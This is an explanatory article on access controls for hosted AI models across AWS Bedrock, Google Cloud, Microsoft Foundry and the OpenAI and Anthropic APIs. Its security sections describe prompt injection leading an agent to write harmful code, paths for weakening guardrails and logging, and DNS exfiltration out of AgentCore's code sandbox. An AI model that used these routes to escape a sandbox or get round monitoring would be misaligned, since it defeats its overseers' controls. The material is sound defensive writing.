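# Identity and access controls on AI platforms, and the security duties of the companies that host them

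## How access to a hosted model is controlled, and who secures which part

Organisations that deploy AI models usually run them on someone else's computers. The company that operates those computers, and the networks and management software around them, is the hosting provider, or host. Its customers are called tenants. Many tenants share one platform, so the host has to keep their data, models and programs separate. Identity and access management is the set of controls that determine who is making a request on the platform and whether to allow it.

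A principal is any identity that can make a request. It proves its identity with a credential, which is a secret string or a signed token. A policy is a written rule stating which actions a principal may take, on which resources and under what conditions. A role is a named set of permissions that a principal can hold permanently or temporarily. Most principals are programs, and an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person is called a service account. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the ratio of machine identities to human ones inside companies at more than 80 to 1, and in its glossary at as much as 144 to 1, a gap that suggests the counts are not very precise.

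### Four ways to run a model on someone else's machines

A tenant that rents GPUs, the processors on which AI models run, gets computing power and supplies nearly everything else. CoreWeave, a company that specialises in such rentals (a GPU cloud), divides responsibility at the node, one server in the cluster. It supplies a working node with an operating system image, GPU drivers and a fast network, and it runs the control plane, the software that assigns jobs to nodes. The tenant is responsible for whatever it runs on the nodes: its packaged programs, its data, and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This division varies by product. On virtual servers, CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* leaves the guest operating system and its firewall settings to the tenant.

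An MLOps platform is a service for training, storing, deploying and monitoring models, and it runs code that the tenant supplies. Examples include Amazon SageMaker AI and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. On these platforms, the host also provides ready-made software images that the tenant works inside.

In a model marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, the tenant picks a finished model from a catalogue and the cloud company runs it. According to *Data protection* from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), each model developer delivers its software to AWS, which copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates and the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore cannot see tenants' prompts or the model's answers. However, certain models are available only to tenants that switch on a setting which, according to AWS's *Data retention*, lets Bedrock keep their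 data and share it with the developer.

The last arrangement is the direct model API, in which a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs its own model and sells access to it through network requests. The tenant has an account, credentials and its own application, but no access to the servers or weight files.

| | Rented GPUs | MLOps platform | Model marketplace | Direct model API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
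| Hardware | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| Operating system | Host publishes images, tenant chooses among them; tenant alone on virtual servers | Host publishes images, tenant must keep to the current one | Host | Host |
| Model weights | Tenant | Tenant, for its own models | Host, running the developer's copy | Host, which is also the developer |
| Credentials | Tenant assigns and guards, host checks | Tenant assigns and guards, host checks | Tenant assigns and guards, host checks | Tenant assigns and guards, host checks |
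| Application | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |

This division of work is called the shared responsibility model. AWS's *Configure security in Amazon SageMaker AI* applies the company's general version of it to machine learning, in which the host handles security "of" the cloud and the tenant handles security "in" the cloud. As a tenant moves from rented GPUs towards a direct API, the host takes over more of these duties, but the tenant remains responsible for credentials and the application. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) likewise leaves data, accounts and access policies with the customer under every type of cloud service, and warns that customers often assume the host does more than it does.

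In the operating system row, a host can fulfill its whole duty by publishing a fix while the tenant goes on running the flawed version for months. Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility* commits Google to building new images as vulnerabilities are discovered, but the tenant has to configure its services to use the latest version or upgrade manually. Similarly, on CoreWeave, the tenant's update settings control when the platform stages a new image, and a node already in service needs a reboot to receive it.

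Attempts to define this split for AI are recent and a bit rough. Microsoft divides an AI system into platform, application and usage layers, and its general rule is that whoever performs a task also secures it. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition under the standards body OASIS, uses five layers and calls for exactly one accountable party per component. Its worked example is a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows hostile instructions hidden in text it reads. The model's developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack, and the platform for the isolation that limits the damage. The application's developer is accountable for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot from the data, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and deciding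 what the chatbot could reach.

That is a useful way to analyse an incident, but CoSAI's summary table is much less useful. For rented infrastructure, it marks all five layers as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although its legend defines those labels as mutually exclusive. A tenant in a dispute would do better to consult the host's documentation and terms of service, to which the NSA also directs customers. CoSAI is clear that, for identity, the platform must supply sound access controls and the deploying organisation is accountable for how it uses them.

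### One request, from the program to the log

Suppose a hospital's program asks a hosted model to summarise a discharge letter. The host first authenticates the request by checking the credential to establish which principal is calling. It then decides whether that principal may use the model, a step called authorisation. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes a step between the two, in which the platform gathers the facts about the request that determine which policies apply.

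The host then checks the request against a quota, which limits either the rate of use (so many requests or words a minute) or the amount of money spent. Quotas mainly share out scarce computing power and prevent surprise bills, but they also limit how much a thief with a working credential can use or spend. If the request passes, the host runs the model and returns the summary. When the tenant supplies its own code, as on an MLOps platform, the job runs under an execution role, whose permissions are separate from those of the person who started it.

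Callers can see these checks in the error codes they receive. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 401 for failed authentication, such as a malformed or revoked key, and 403 for an authenticated principal that lacks permission. An engineer who sees a 403 therefore knows that the credential works but the permissions are wrong. A principal that sends requests too fast gets a 429, and a tenant that reaches a spending limit it set itself usually gets a 400.

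The last step is the log entry, which records which principal did what, and when. On AWS, CloudTrail records this activity, and AWS recommends that the tenant set it up. The tenant is also responsible for reading the log. According to the NSA, hosts are not responsible for noticing that someone is exploiting a customer's mistake. A log can only distinguish callers that have separate identities, so if six programs share one API key, all six look like the same caller, and an investigator cannot tell which of them leaked the key. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* cites this problem as one reason to give each program its own service account.

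### The decision rule

Authorisation on the large clouds comes down to one rule. A request passes only if some policy allows it, no policy denies it, and it falls within any outer limit the organisation has set. In set notation, let A be everything that the tenant's policies allow a principal to do, D everything that any policy denies it, and L₁ to Lₙ the outer limits. The permitted actions are then

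(A ∩ L₁ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ) \ D

The set of granted actions is the union of all allow policies, so a grant in any one policy is enough to include an action. Limits can only narrow that set, so an action that every limit includes still fails if no policy allows it. A written prohibition, called an explicit deny, overrides any number of grants. The system also refuses any action that no policy mentions, which engineers call an implicit deny.

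In the hospital example, the program's role allows it to call any model in any region, but the hospital's central IT department has set an outer limit that permits only European data centres. The program can therefore call a model in Frankfurt but not the same model in Virginia, even though its role allows the Virginia call and no policy denies it.

AWS (2025) describes the order in which the platform checks permissions, and the exceptions. The platform first checks for explicit denials. It then checks two types of organisation-wide limit, one capping what an account's principals may do and the other capping what anyone may do to the account's resources. Next, it checks the grants attached to the resource, then those attached to the principal. Finally, it checks the permissions boundary, which caps what one user or role may do, and the session policy, which caps what one temporary session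 may do.

One exception is the account's root user, which starts with full access instead of none. Another, which is easier to miss, applies when a policy on a resource directly names a particular user or session in the same account. That grant takes effect even if the permissions boundary leaves the action out. Administrators therefore can't rely on the boundary alone to block an action, but an explicit denial will block it because AWS checks for denials first.

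Google's version has the same three parts under other names. Google Cloud's *Policy types* describes boundary policies, deny policies and allow policies, any of which can block a request. If the system cannot evaluate a relevant boundary policy, it refuses access, so a fault in that check locks people out. A role granted on a project also applies to every resource inside the project. This saves work but makes it easy to grant far more access than intended.

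Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role and assigns the role to principals. An auditor can then list the principals who hold that role. Roles become harder to manage when access depends on a combination of conditions, such as a particular department, a particular region and test data only, because each combination needs its own role.

Attribute-based access control checks each request against a policy instead of a list of permitted users. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it as a decision based on attributes of the requester, the resource, the action and sometimes the surroundings. *Attribute Based Access Control*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a cardiology department where a new nurse practitioner with the right attributes gets access to the right records without anyone editing a rule. The drawback is that anyone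 who can change an attribute can grant access, so the directory that stores job titles and departments becomes a security system, even if its owners don't think of it as one.

### What a thief gains from a key and from a token

The decision rule does not verify the principal's identity, so a thief who presents a valid credential gets the same access as its owner, even when the rule works correctly.

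An API key is a long-lived secret string, and the host grants access to whoever presents it. A thief who copies one from a code repository or configuration file can do everything the key permits until somebody notices and deletes it. Kurtz and Krawiecka call API keys a primary target of state-sponsored credential theft because the access they give is persistent and often broad. Some hosts let keys expire (Anthropic lists an expired key among the causes of a 401 error), but an API key can work without an expiry date.

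A short-lived token also works for whoever holds it, but it expires. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* allows lifetimes from 60 seconds to 24 hours, with a default of one hour. A thief who copies a token with the default lifetime can use it for at most an hour. By default, the token gives the same access as an ordinary API key for the same workspace, so the short lifetime limits how long the thief has access but not what they can do with it. A thief who controls the machine where the program runs doesn't need to copy a token, because they can use that machine to get a new one whenever the old one expires.

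OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a certificate-based form in which the program must send an accepted certificate along with the token on each request, so a copied token is not enough by itself.

### Workload identity federation, step by step

A program has to prove its identity to get a token, and if it does so with a stored secret, a thief can steal that secret instead. Workload identity federation avoids the stored secret by relying on a signed statement from the system that runs the program. A cloud provider can sign a statement identifying the server a program is running on. GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically when developers change their code, can sign one identifying the repository that started the job.

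An administrator first registers the outside system as a trusted issuer, creates a service account, and writes a rule connecting the two. After that, the exchange runs without people:

1. The issuer gives the program a signed statement, in a format called a JSON Web Token. It names the issuer, the audience (the service the statement is meant for), the subject (the program or job it describes) and an expiry time.
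2. The program sends the statement to the model host and identifies the rule or service account it wants to use.
3. The host checks the signature against the issuer's public keys, compares issuer and audience with the values the administrator registered, and tests the remaining details against the rule. The audience check stops anyone from taking a statement made out to some other service and using it here.
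4. If everything matches, the host returns a short-lived access token for the service account.
5. The program attaches the token to its requests. When the token expires, the program has to go through the exchange again with a valid statement.

The rule in step 3 is a small-scale form of attribute-based access control. In OpenAI's worked example, a GitHub statement must carry the right issuer, a subject that begins with the name of one repository, and a value that combines the repository with its main branch. Without that last condition, a job on any branch of the repository could obtain a token, including a branch with unreviewed code. OpenAI also refuses the exchange if more than one active mapping fits, and it never merges permissions from different mappings.

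An Anthropic token lasts for the lifetime set in the rule or twice the time left on the statement behind it, whichever is shorter, but never less than 60 seconds. If the rule uses the default lifetime of an hour and the statement expires in ten minutes, the token lasts twenty minutes. By default, a statement with a serial number works only once, so a thief who intercepts it after the exchange cannot exchange it for another token. Tenants can turn this protection off for an issuer that cannot produce fresh statements fast enough, but Anthropic advises doing so only as a last resort.

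The most likely failure is a leftover API key. Anthropic's software looks for an API key in the program's settings before it tries federation, so a team can set up federation correctly, leave the old key in place, and keep using it without knowing. Even after the team removes the key from the settings, any copy of it works until someone deletes the key itself. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gives the federation settings priority over an API key.

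Federation also moves trust to another company. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* shows a program on Google's servers exchanging a Google-signed statement for access to Claude. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with other identity providers* explains how Google accepts outside statements. In the first case, the security of an Anthropic account depends on Google's signing system and on who can start programs under the right Google identity. Anthropic acknowledges that federation is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the statement. Federation is still worthwhile for most tenants, since they already depended on that provider and now have one fewer secret to lose.

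### Where identity controls stop

Tenant isolation is separate from the controls above, which govern requests made through the platform's normal entry points. It consists of the barriers between customers who share hardware, networks or management software, and the host builds and maintains them. CoreWeave, for example, keeps its tenants' networks apart itself.

If such a barrier fails, one tenant's program may be able to read another's memory or files directly, without making a request that the decision rule could refuse. Even flawless policies and sixty-second tokens won't protect the victim, because the intruder never presents a credential, and the victim's log may well show nothing. Strong isolation doesn't protect a tenant whose key has been stolen, because the thief authenticates as a legitimate principal and uses that principal's permissions, though it still keeps the thief away from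 other tenants.

A tenant can check its own policies by reading them and trying a forbidden request to see whether it fails. But the NSA notes that tenants usually cannot run security tests on the underlying infrastructure and have to rely on third-party assessments and certificates.

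## Amazon Bedrock: model access through a cloud's general identity system

Amazon Bedrock relies on IAM, the identity system that also controls access to storage, databases and servers on AWS. A hospital that keeps its records on AWS can therefore use its existing roles and policies to control access to a language model. IAM also gives administrators finer control over individual models than they get on Google's or Microsoft's platform. Because AWS services share IAM, a permission elsewhere in the account, such as one on a storage folder, can change what an AI application does.

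### Which identity features Bedrock supports

Bedrock supports most IAM features, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock works with IAM*. Administrators can attach policies to users and roles, add conditions based on details of a request, and grant access based on tags, which are labels on principals or resources. Programs can use temporary credentials. Bedrock can also assume a service role that the tenant gives it, for example to let an agent read the tenant's documents.

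Tags work on resources the tenant creates, such as an application inference profile, which is a named entry point to a model for a particular application. The hospital could tag one profile "oncology" and admit only roles that carry the same tag.

An administrator attaches a resource-based policy to a resource to name who may use it. According to the newer of two copies of an AWS page, Bedrock supports these policies only for guardrails (the filters it applies to prompts and answers) and for the profiles that route guardrail requests between regions. The older copy lists no support, but the newer one is consistent with AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock*, which includes permissions to write, read and delete such policies. So a central security team can own a guardrail and let other accounts apply it, but a tenant can't attach a policy to a foundation model, the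 general-purpose kind in Bedrock's catalogue. Rules about who may call a model go mainly on the principals or on the whole organisation. AgentCore, AWS's separate service for running AI agents, has its own resource-based policies, which AWS documents separately.

Some tenants used to control access to models through Bedrock's Model Access page. AWS now tells them to use IAM and organisation-wide policies instead, because new models are available immediately. A role that may call "any model" can therefore gain access to new models without anyone at the hospital editing a policy.

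### One model, one network

The following policy lets the hospital's discharge-letter program call a single model from a single private network.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "SummariseLetters",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-central-1::foundation-model/MODEL-ID",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0ab12cd34ef567890" }
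    }
  }]
}
```

- `Version` is the edition of AWS's policy language. It looks like the date of the policy, but it isn't.
- `Statement` holds the rules, of which there is only one here.
- `Sid` is a label for human readers and has no effect.
- `Effect` makes the rule a grant. The alternative is `Deny`.
- `Action` is the operation. AWS's list of actions shows that this one name also covers Converse, a chat-style call, and StartAsyncInvoke, which runs a request in the background. An application that shows answers word by word needs a second permission for streaming.
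- `Resource` is the model, in AWS's Frankfurt region. The two colons in a row mark an empty field where an account number would normally go, since a foundation model doesn't belong to any tenant's account. `MODEL-ID` stands for the model's name in the catalogue.
- `Condition` requires the request to come from one virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network that the tenant defines inside AWS. AWS supplies this value only when the request travels through a private endpoint in that network, so the hospital has to set one up.

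AWS allows the program to call the named model through that endpoint as long as the organisation's limits permit the call and no policy denies it.

If the program requests a different model, the request fails because no policy grants it. A request also fails if someone copies the program's credentials and calls the permitted model from home, because the call has no VPC value and so doesn't meet the grant's condition. A network condition is therefore one of the few controls that still help after credentials are stolen.

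Both refusals are implicit denies, so a broader grant would override them. If a colleague later attaches AWS's ready-made full-access policy to the same role, both requests will pass. To keep the network rule in force even then, the hospital needs a second statement that explicitly denies any model call from outside its network.

Finally, suppose the hospital's central IT department bans the model everywhere with a service control policy (SCP), one of the organisation-wide limits described earlier. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* includes a suitable SCP and notes that denying InvokeModel also blocks Converse. The program's request now fails even though its own policy hasn't changed. As the engineering blog Barking Iguana points out, SCPs apply only to member accounts, so the account that manages the organisation is exempt, which is a good reason not to run AI applications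 in it.

An organisation-wide deny can return a misleading error code. Classmethod's *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock* records a 403 on one Bedrock endpoint and a 401 on another. An engineer who assumes the 401 means a bad credential, as it does on Anthropic's API, would waste time replacing a working key. The error message is more useful because it identifies the denied action and mentions the SCP.

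### Two endpoints with separate permissions

Bedrock accepts model requests at two endpoints, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and AWS's *Making inference requests* recommends bedrock-runtime for new applications. The two endpoints use different permission names. On bedrock-mantle, a program needs `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference`, which AWS grants on a project, with a condition to restrict the model. The hospital's policy therefore grants no access to bedrock-mantle. More worryingly, a ban that lists only `bedrock:` actions doesn't block requests to it.

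Even on the recommended endpoint, the one-model policy is too narrow for programs that use the Responses API, a request format from OpenAI. They also need permission on the account's default project.

In January 2026 a researcher at the cloud security company Sonrai Security found that a correctly written ban could fail on the mantle endpoint. The company's *Cracks in the Bedrock* describes a test in which the researcher denied every mantle action through an organisation-wide SCP and then tried three kinds of credential. AWS refused the ordinary signed request and the short-term API key but accepted the long-term API key. A deny attached directly to the user did block the long-term key, so only the SCP was failing. The result was the same for every mantle permission tested.

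AWS reports that the gap lasted from December 4, 2025 to January 26, 2026, with no affected customers. Sonrai Security dates full enforcement to January 29. Sonrai considers the problem relatively minor, because few tenants use long-term keys and few permissions were involved, and it praises the speed of the fix. Still, for about seven weeks AWS did not fully apply one of the limits in the decision rule, and a tenant could have discovered this only by testing, not by reading its own policies.

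A tenant could also have gained access to the new endpoint without asking for it, because AWS added mantle permissions to the AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess policy around the time of the launch. AWS maintains this policy, and many keys use it by default.

### Requests that cross regions

A cross-region inference profile routes each request to one of several regions, depending on where there is capacity. The program needs permission for the profile and for the model in every region the profile can use, so a profile that spans three regions requires four entries in the policy's `Resource` line. AWS traces some refused calls to roles or SCPs that leave out a destination region.

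An administrator can also require a program to reach a model only through a chosen profile. AWS's *Prerequisites for inference profiles* explains how. The condition key to use is `bedrock:InferenceProfileArn`, as in the document's examples, although its main text gives the key as `aws:InferenceProfileArn`.

Global profiles have no fixed list of regions, which is a problem for a hospital that has promised to keep patient data in Europe. When a request uses a global profile, AWS sets the requested region to "unspecified", so an explicit deny on that value blocks global routing. A policy that denies every region outside an approved European list also blocks these requests, because "unspecified" isn't on the list, but a policy that denies only certain named regions lets them through.

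### Bedrock's own API keys

In July 2025 AWS added API keys to Bedrock so that developers could make a first call without learning AWS's request-signing system. The two types of key differ in how long they last and in other important ways.

A short-term key lasts until the session that created it ends, up to a maximum of 12 hours. It carries the permissions of whoever generated it and, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*, works only in the region where they generated it. A long-term key belongs to a new IAM user that Bedrock creates, and AWS allows lifetimes from one day to no expiry. Unless the tenant changes it, the new user gets AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess, which, unlike the hospital's single-model policy, covers all models. AWS's *API keys* recommends long-term keys only for exploration.

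An administrator can revoke a long-term key by deactivating, resetting or deleting it. None of these work for a short-term key, so the administrator has to end the session behind it or attach a policy that denies `bedrock:CallWithBearerToken`, the permission to use any Bedrock API key on the main endpoint. The mantle endpoint has its own version of this permission, so a complete ban has to deny both.

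Organisations can stop the problem earlier by controlling who creates keys. In September 2025 AWS (2025) introduced conditions that govern the creation, expiry and type of keys. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes one policy that blocks the keys and another that restricts long-term keys valid beyond 30 days. Most organisations with production systems have little reason to allow long-term keys, since a stolen one works until it expires or an administrator revokes it.

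### What the logs contain

By default, AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records that a principal called a model, but not the prompt or the answer. It doesn't record the API key either. The default history goes back 90 days, and a tenant that wants a longer history has to set up its own archive. Tenants also have to opt in to recording some activity, including calls to Bedrock agents and searches of knowledge bases, the document collections that models can consult.

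Recording the text itself requires a separate feature, model invocation logging, which is off until the tenant switches it on. Without it, the hospital could discover that someone had used a stolen credential to call a model 40,000 times, but not what they had asked. Once logging is on, however, the log contains discharge letters, so anyone who can read it can read patient data.

### Permissions that are stronger than they look

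In March 2026 the security company XM Cyber published eight ways to turn modest permissions into control of a Bedrock application (The Hacker News, 2026). In each, the attacker already holds some permission, and some of these permissions sound harmless. None of the attacks exploits a flaw in a model or in Bedrock.

| Permission | What it seems to allow | What it can give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
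| Change invocation logging settings | Housekeeping | A copy of every later prompt |
| Read a knowledge base's source files | Access to one storage folder | The raw documents, without going through the model |
| View a knowledge base's settings, with access to its stored credentials | Inspection | Full control of the search index |
| Edit an agent (`bedrock:UpdateAgent`) | Adjusting instructions | The agent's internal instructions and, with permission to add tools, actions such as database changes |
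| Update the code of a function that an agent uses | Routine software maintenance | Data passing through the agent's tools, and influence over its answers |
| Edit a flow (`bedrock:UpdateFlow`) | Rearranging steps | Copies of inputs and outputs, and removal of authorisation checks |
| Edit or delete a guardrail | Tuning a filter | Weaker filters, or none |
| Edit a shared prompt (`bedrock:UpdatePrompt`) | Changing some text | Influence over every agent and flow that uses the prompt |

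The function-code permission is the easiest to overlook, because it belongs to Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs. An auditor who searches for principals with Bedrock permissions won't find it. Reading the source files likewise takes only a storage permission. The shared prompt is dangerous because it can be changed without redeploying the application, so tools that watch for new releases may not detect the change.

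The Hacker News article overstates two things. It describes Bedrock as logging every model interaction, but Bedrock logs only the call, not its contents, unless the tenant has turned on content logging. The article also presents each path as starting from a single low-level permission. AWS's list of actions shows that editing an agent, editing a flow and changing the logging settings can each involve a second permission, to pass a role to a service. A tenant that tightly restricts role-passing is therefore less exposed to these three paths. XM Cyber also built a product launch around the research. It tested the paths it reports but gives no evidence that criminals have used them.

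The findings are still a useful guide to which permissions a tenant should separate. An application that answers questions doesn't need to edit its own instructions, filters or logs. Parizer and Peleg, researchers at the security company Varonis, recommend one role for deploying an AI system and another for running it, plus explicit denies on the secrets that knowledge bases use. The hospital's one-line permission to invoke a model is already separate in this way, because it includes none of the permissions in the table.

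### The dispute over AgentCore's sandbox

AgentCore includes a Code Interpreter, which runs programs, often ones that an AI agent has just written. A hostile document might trick the agent into writing a harmful program, so it is very important to control which networks the interpreter can reach. Tenants choose among a public mode with full internet access, a sandbox mode, and a VPC mode that connects to the tenant's own private network. AWS originally described the sandbox as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

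*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), by the security company BeyondTrust, showed that the sandbox blocked ordinary connections but still allowed lookups in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. BeyondTrust demonstrated that these lookups could carry data out of the sandbox and instructions into it. The sandbox lacked a control restricting which names it could look up.

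BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced it within days. AWS deployed a fix on November 1, then withdrew it, citing "other factors", and promised a more robust one. On December 23 it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead of fixing the problem. AWS scored the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 gift card. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently reported the same problem in November and got a similar answer.

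AWS said the service worked as intended. Sandbox mode is meant to give access to Amazon S3, AWS's file storage, with very little configuration, and a program has to look up S3's address before it can connect. Customers who wanted complete isolation could use VPC mode, which AWS said gave them full control over DNS. In *Resource management*, AWS now promises only "limited external network access" in the sandbox.

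This explains why the sandbox needed some DNS, but not why it had to be able to look up any name on the internet. AWS closed the channel on April 15, 2026, a month after BeyondTrust publicly disclosed it. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the sandbox eleven days later and found that it could still look up AWS names and connect to S3, while lookups of outside names failed. The storage feature therefore didn't require unrestricted DNS. Gebala wondered whether Unit 42 might have described public mode, but a simpler explanation is that Unit 42 published on April 7, before the fix.

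Gebala also tested VPC mode, the alternative that AWS had recommended. On a network with no route to the internet, the interpreter could still look up outside domain names. Adding a DNS firewall, an AWS product that filters lookups, stopped this. Gebala didn't try to send data out, but the result suggests that a tenant who followed AWS's advice to use VPC mode but skipped the firewall would still have had the same weakness. AWS had mentioned the firewall to Unit 42 as a specific remedy.

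The interpreter's execution role determined how much an attacker could have taken. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket and every stored secret in the account. A role confined to one folder would have limited the exposure to that folder. Restricting the role was also the only step tenants could take in sandbox mode, where AWS runs the network. Under AWS's compliance check *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, neither public nor sandbox mode qualifies as a private network.

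### The same four requests on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google's model platform and Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for hosted models, can both support the hospital's program. They put the controls in different places, which changes what happens when the program requests the wrong model and when the organisation-wide deny applies.

On Google Cloud, the administrator would usually start with a predefined role, Vertex AI User. It lets the program call models, but it also grants access to much of the rest of the platform and doesn't limit the program to one model. A custom role can remove the extra permissions. To limit the choice of models, the administrator sets an organisation policy that lists which ones a project may use. The policy applies to everyone in the project, so two programs that need different models are easier to manage in separate projects.

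Google restricts network access with a service perimeter, a boundary around a group of projects that blocks outside requests unless an exception allows them. By default, the perimeter accepts requests from any network that belongs to those projects, so it is less precise than Bedrock's condition on a single VPC. But it also protects storage and other supported services, which would help prevent someone from copying the hospital's documents out by another route.

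In Foundry, a tenant first deploys a model to a resource and then calls the deployment. A program running in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can use a managed identity that Azure creates for it. The program then gets short-lived tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity system, so the tenant has no secret to store. The administrator normally assigns the program's role on the whole resource, which lets it call every model deployed there. To limit the program to one deployment, the administrator can give it a resource that contains only that deployment. The administrator also turns off public network access to the resource and connects it to the hospital's private network.

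| Request | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, right network | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wrong model | Fails, because the policy covers one model | Fails if an organisation policy restricts models; the user role alone allows it | Fails if the model isn't deployed on that resource; otherwise passes |
| Wrong network | Fails on the VPC condition | Fails at the service perimeter | Fails on the resource's network settings |
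| Right model, banned across the organisation | Fails on the SCP | Fails on an organisation-level model restriction | Azure Policy blocks new deployments, but calls to an existing one continue |

The last row shows the most important difference. Azure Policy, Microsoft's tool for organisation-wide rules, acts when someone creates or changes a resource, so an administrator who bans a model already in use also has to find and delete the existing deployments, or remove the roles of the programs that call them.

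Foundry resources also have access keys, and a caller with a key bypasses the role assignments. The network settings still apply, but the log doesn't show which program made the call. Key access stays on until administrators turn it off for each resource, and they can use Azure Policy to require that it be off on new ones.

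## The OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini APIs: organisations, projects and keys

A company that buys access directly from a model developer gets a simpler access control system than a cloud provider's IAM. Its applications usually authenticate with API keys, and the main control is a compartment that separates one application's keys and limits from another's. OpenAI calls this a project, and Anthropic calls it a workspace. Google's Gemini API uses ordinary Google Cloud projects, which may also contain services such as Google Maps, and this sharing led to a serious security problem.

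Suppose a company has a test application and a production application, and hires a contractor to work on the test application for three months. The contractor should be able to call one inexpensive model, spend at most $500 a month and see nothing from production. Their access should end with the contract.

### OpenAI: most limits belong to the project

OpenAI allows up to 2,000 projects per organisation by default, according to *Managing projects in the API platform*. Files and stored conversations stay in the project where they were created, and ordinary members of other projects can't reach them. A company using the API would therefore create one project for each application and add a contractor only to the test project.

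This separation has one gap. Every organisation has a Default project that it can't delete, and other projects can use any model the company has fine-tuned there (trained further on its own data). If the company fine-tuned its production model in the Default project, the contractor's project can use that model.

People get permissions through roles, which can be preset or custom. A person with several roles has the permissions of all of them, and OpenAI describes no equivalent of AWS's explicit deny, so adding a narrow role doesn't cancel a broad one. Contractors should therefore go in a group that has no organisation-wide role and get their access project by project. OpenAI gives read-only access as an example of a role for contractors, but a project viewer can't send requests to a model. A contractor who needs to do that would be better off with a custom role that allows model requests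 and little else.

A request made with a user's key has to pass two tests. The key must carry the relevant permission, and its owner must have a project role that grants the same permission. If K is the set of permissions on the key and R₁ to Rₙ are the sets that the owner's project roles grant, the key can do

K ∩ (R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ)

New user keys default to "All", but even an "All" key can't read files if the contractor's only role is limited to model requests. The "Restricted" setting is more useful for an engineer who has a broad role and wants to give a script a key that can only call the model.

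The key for a new OpenAI service account can read and write everything in its project until an administrator reduces its permissions. OpenAI's *Service accounts* also advises against using the built-in member and owner roles when a custom role would be enough.

Key permissions control types of operation, such as reading files or calling a model. Model choice, rate limits and the spending limit apply to the whole project. If the contractor shares the test project with six employees, all seven people share a $500 limit. To limit only the contractor, the company has to create another project.

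By default, the spending limit only monitors spending, so requests continue after the project reaches $500. The company has to turn on a hard limit to stop them, and even then spending can go slightly over before the limit takes effect.

### Anthropic: who owns the key determines when it stops working

Anthropic's *Authentication* describes three types of key. A personal key acts as its owner and stops working when that person loses access to the organisation. A service account key acts as a service account and stops working when an administrator archives that account. A workspace key is a legacy option that belongs to nobody. It can keep working after its creator leaves, until it expires or an administrator disables or deletes it or archives the workspace.

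The contractor should have a personal key that works only in the test workspace, so that removing the contractor from that workspace disables the key. If the contractor created a workspace key and kept a copy, the copy would still work after the contract ended. A copy of a service account key would also still work. This suits production programs, but the company should replace any service account key the contractor has handled.

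Anthropic also lets the company choose an expiry date when it creates a key. The presets run from three hours to 30 days, and a custom setting could cover the three-month contract. Nobody can change the date later, so the company would have to issue a new key if it extended the contract. An organisation can also set a maximum lifetime for its keys, which removes the option of a key that never expires.

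Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's restricted setting for these keys. The person who creates a key chooses its name, expiry, linked account and workspace, and the key's permissions otherwise come from the linked account.

On Anthropic's platform, every service account can use the Default Workspace as well as any others that an administrator adds. If the company runs production there, a service account key that isn't tied to another workspace can reach it. Workspaces also don't keep out organisation admins, who are admins of every workspace and can't be removed from individual ones, according to Anthropic's *Creating and managing Workspaces in the Claude Console*.

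### Keys that control other people's access

Both companies offer an Admin API that lets programs manage users and compartments. Its credentials are much more dangerous than an ordinary key. According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, the holder of an Admin key can create service accounts and more Admin keys. If a thief has already made a second key, deleting the stolen one won't end the intrusion.

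Anthropic's Admin API can only read, rename, enable or disable existing API keys, not create new ones. This makes a stolen admin credential less useful, but the thief can still invite a new member as a developer, and developers can manage keys. The API can't remove members who have the admin role, so the thief can't use it to lock admins out.

A key that wasn't created for administration can also have these powers. Anthropic's Admin API accepts any personal or service account key that isn't tied to a single workspace, and gives it the same permissions as the linked account. If an administrator creates such a key for a weekend project, the project has administrative access to the whole organisation. Tying the key to one workspace removes that access.

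OpenAI and Anthropic also support workload identity federation, which lets a program obtain a token instead of storing a key. An OpenAI administrator can give a federated token fewer permissions than its service account has, but not more, and the token can never include Admin API permissions. Anthropic lets federated programs administer an organisation, and a token with the admin permission covers the whole organisation even if the rule it is issued under names one workspace. If an organisation lets an automated GitHub job obtain such a token, anyone who can edit the job can become an administrator.

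| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation date | Roles: June 4, 2026; projects: October 25, 2026; federation: November 26, 2026 | Keys: November 24, 2026; Admin API: November 25, 2026 |
| Compartment | Project | Workspace |
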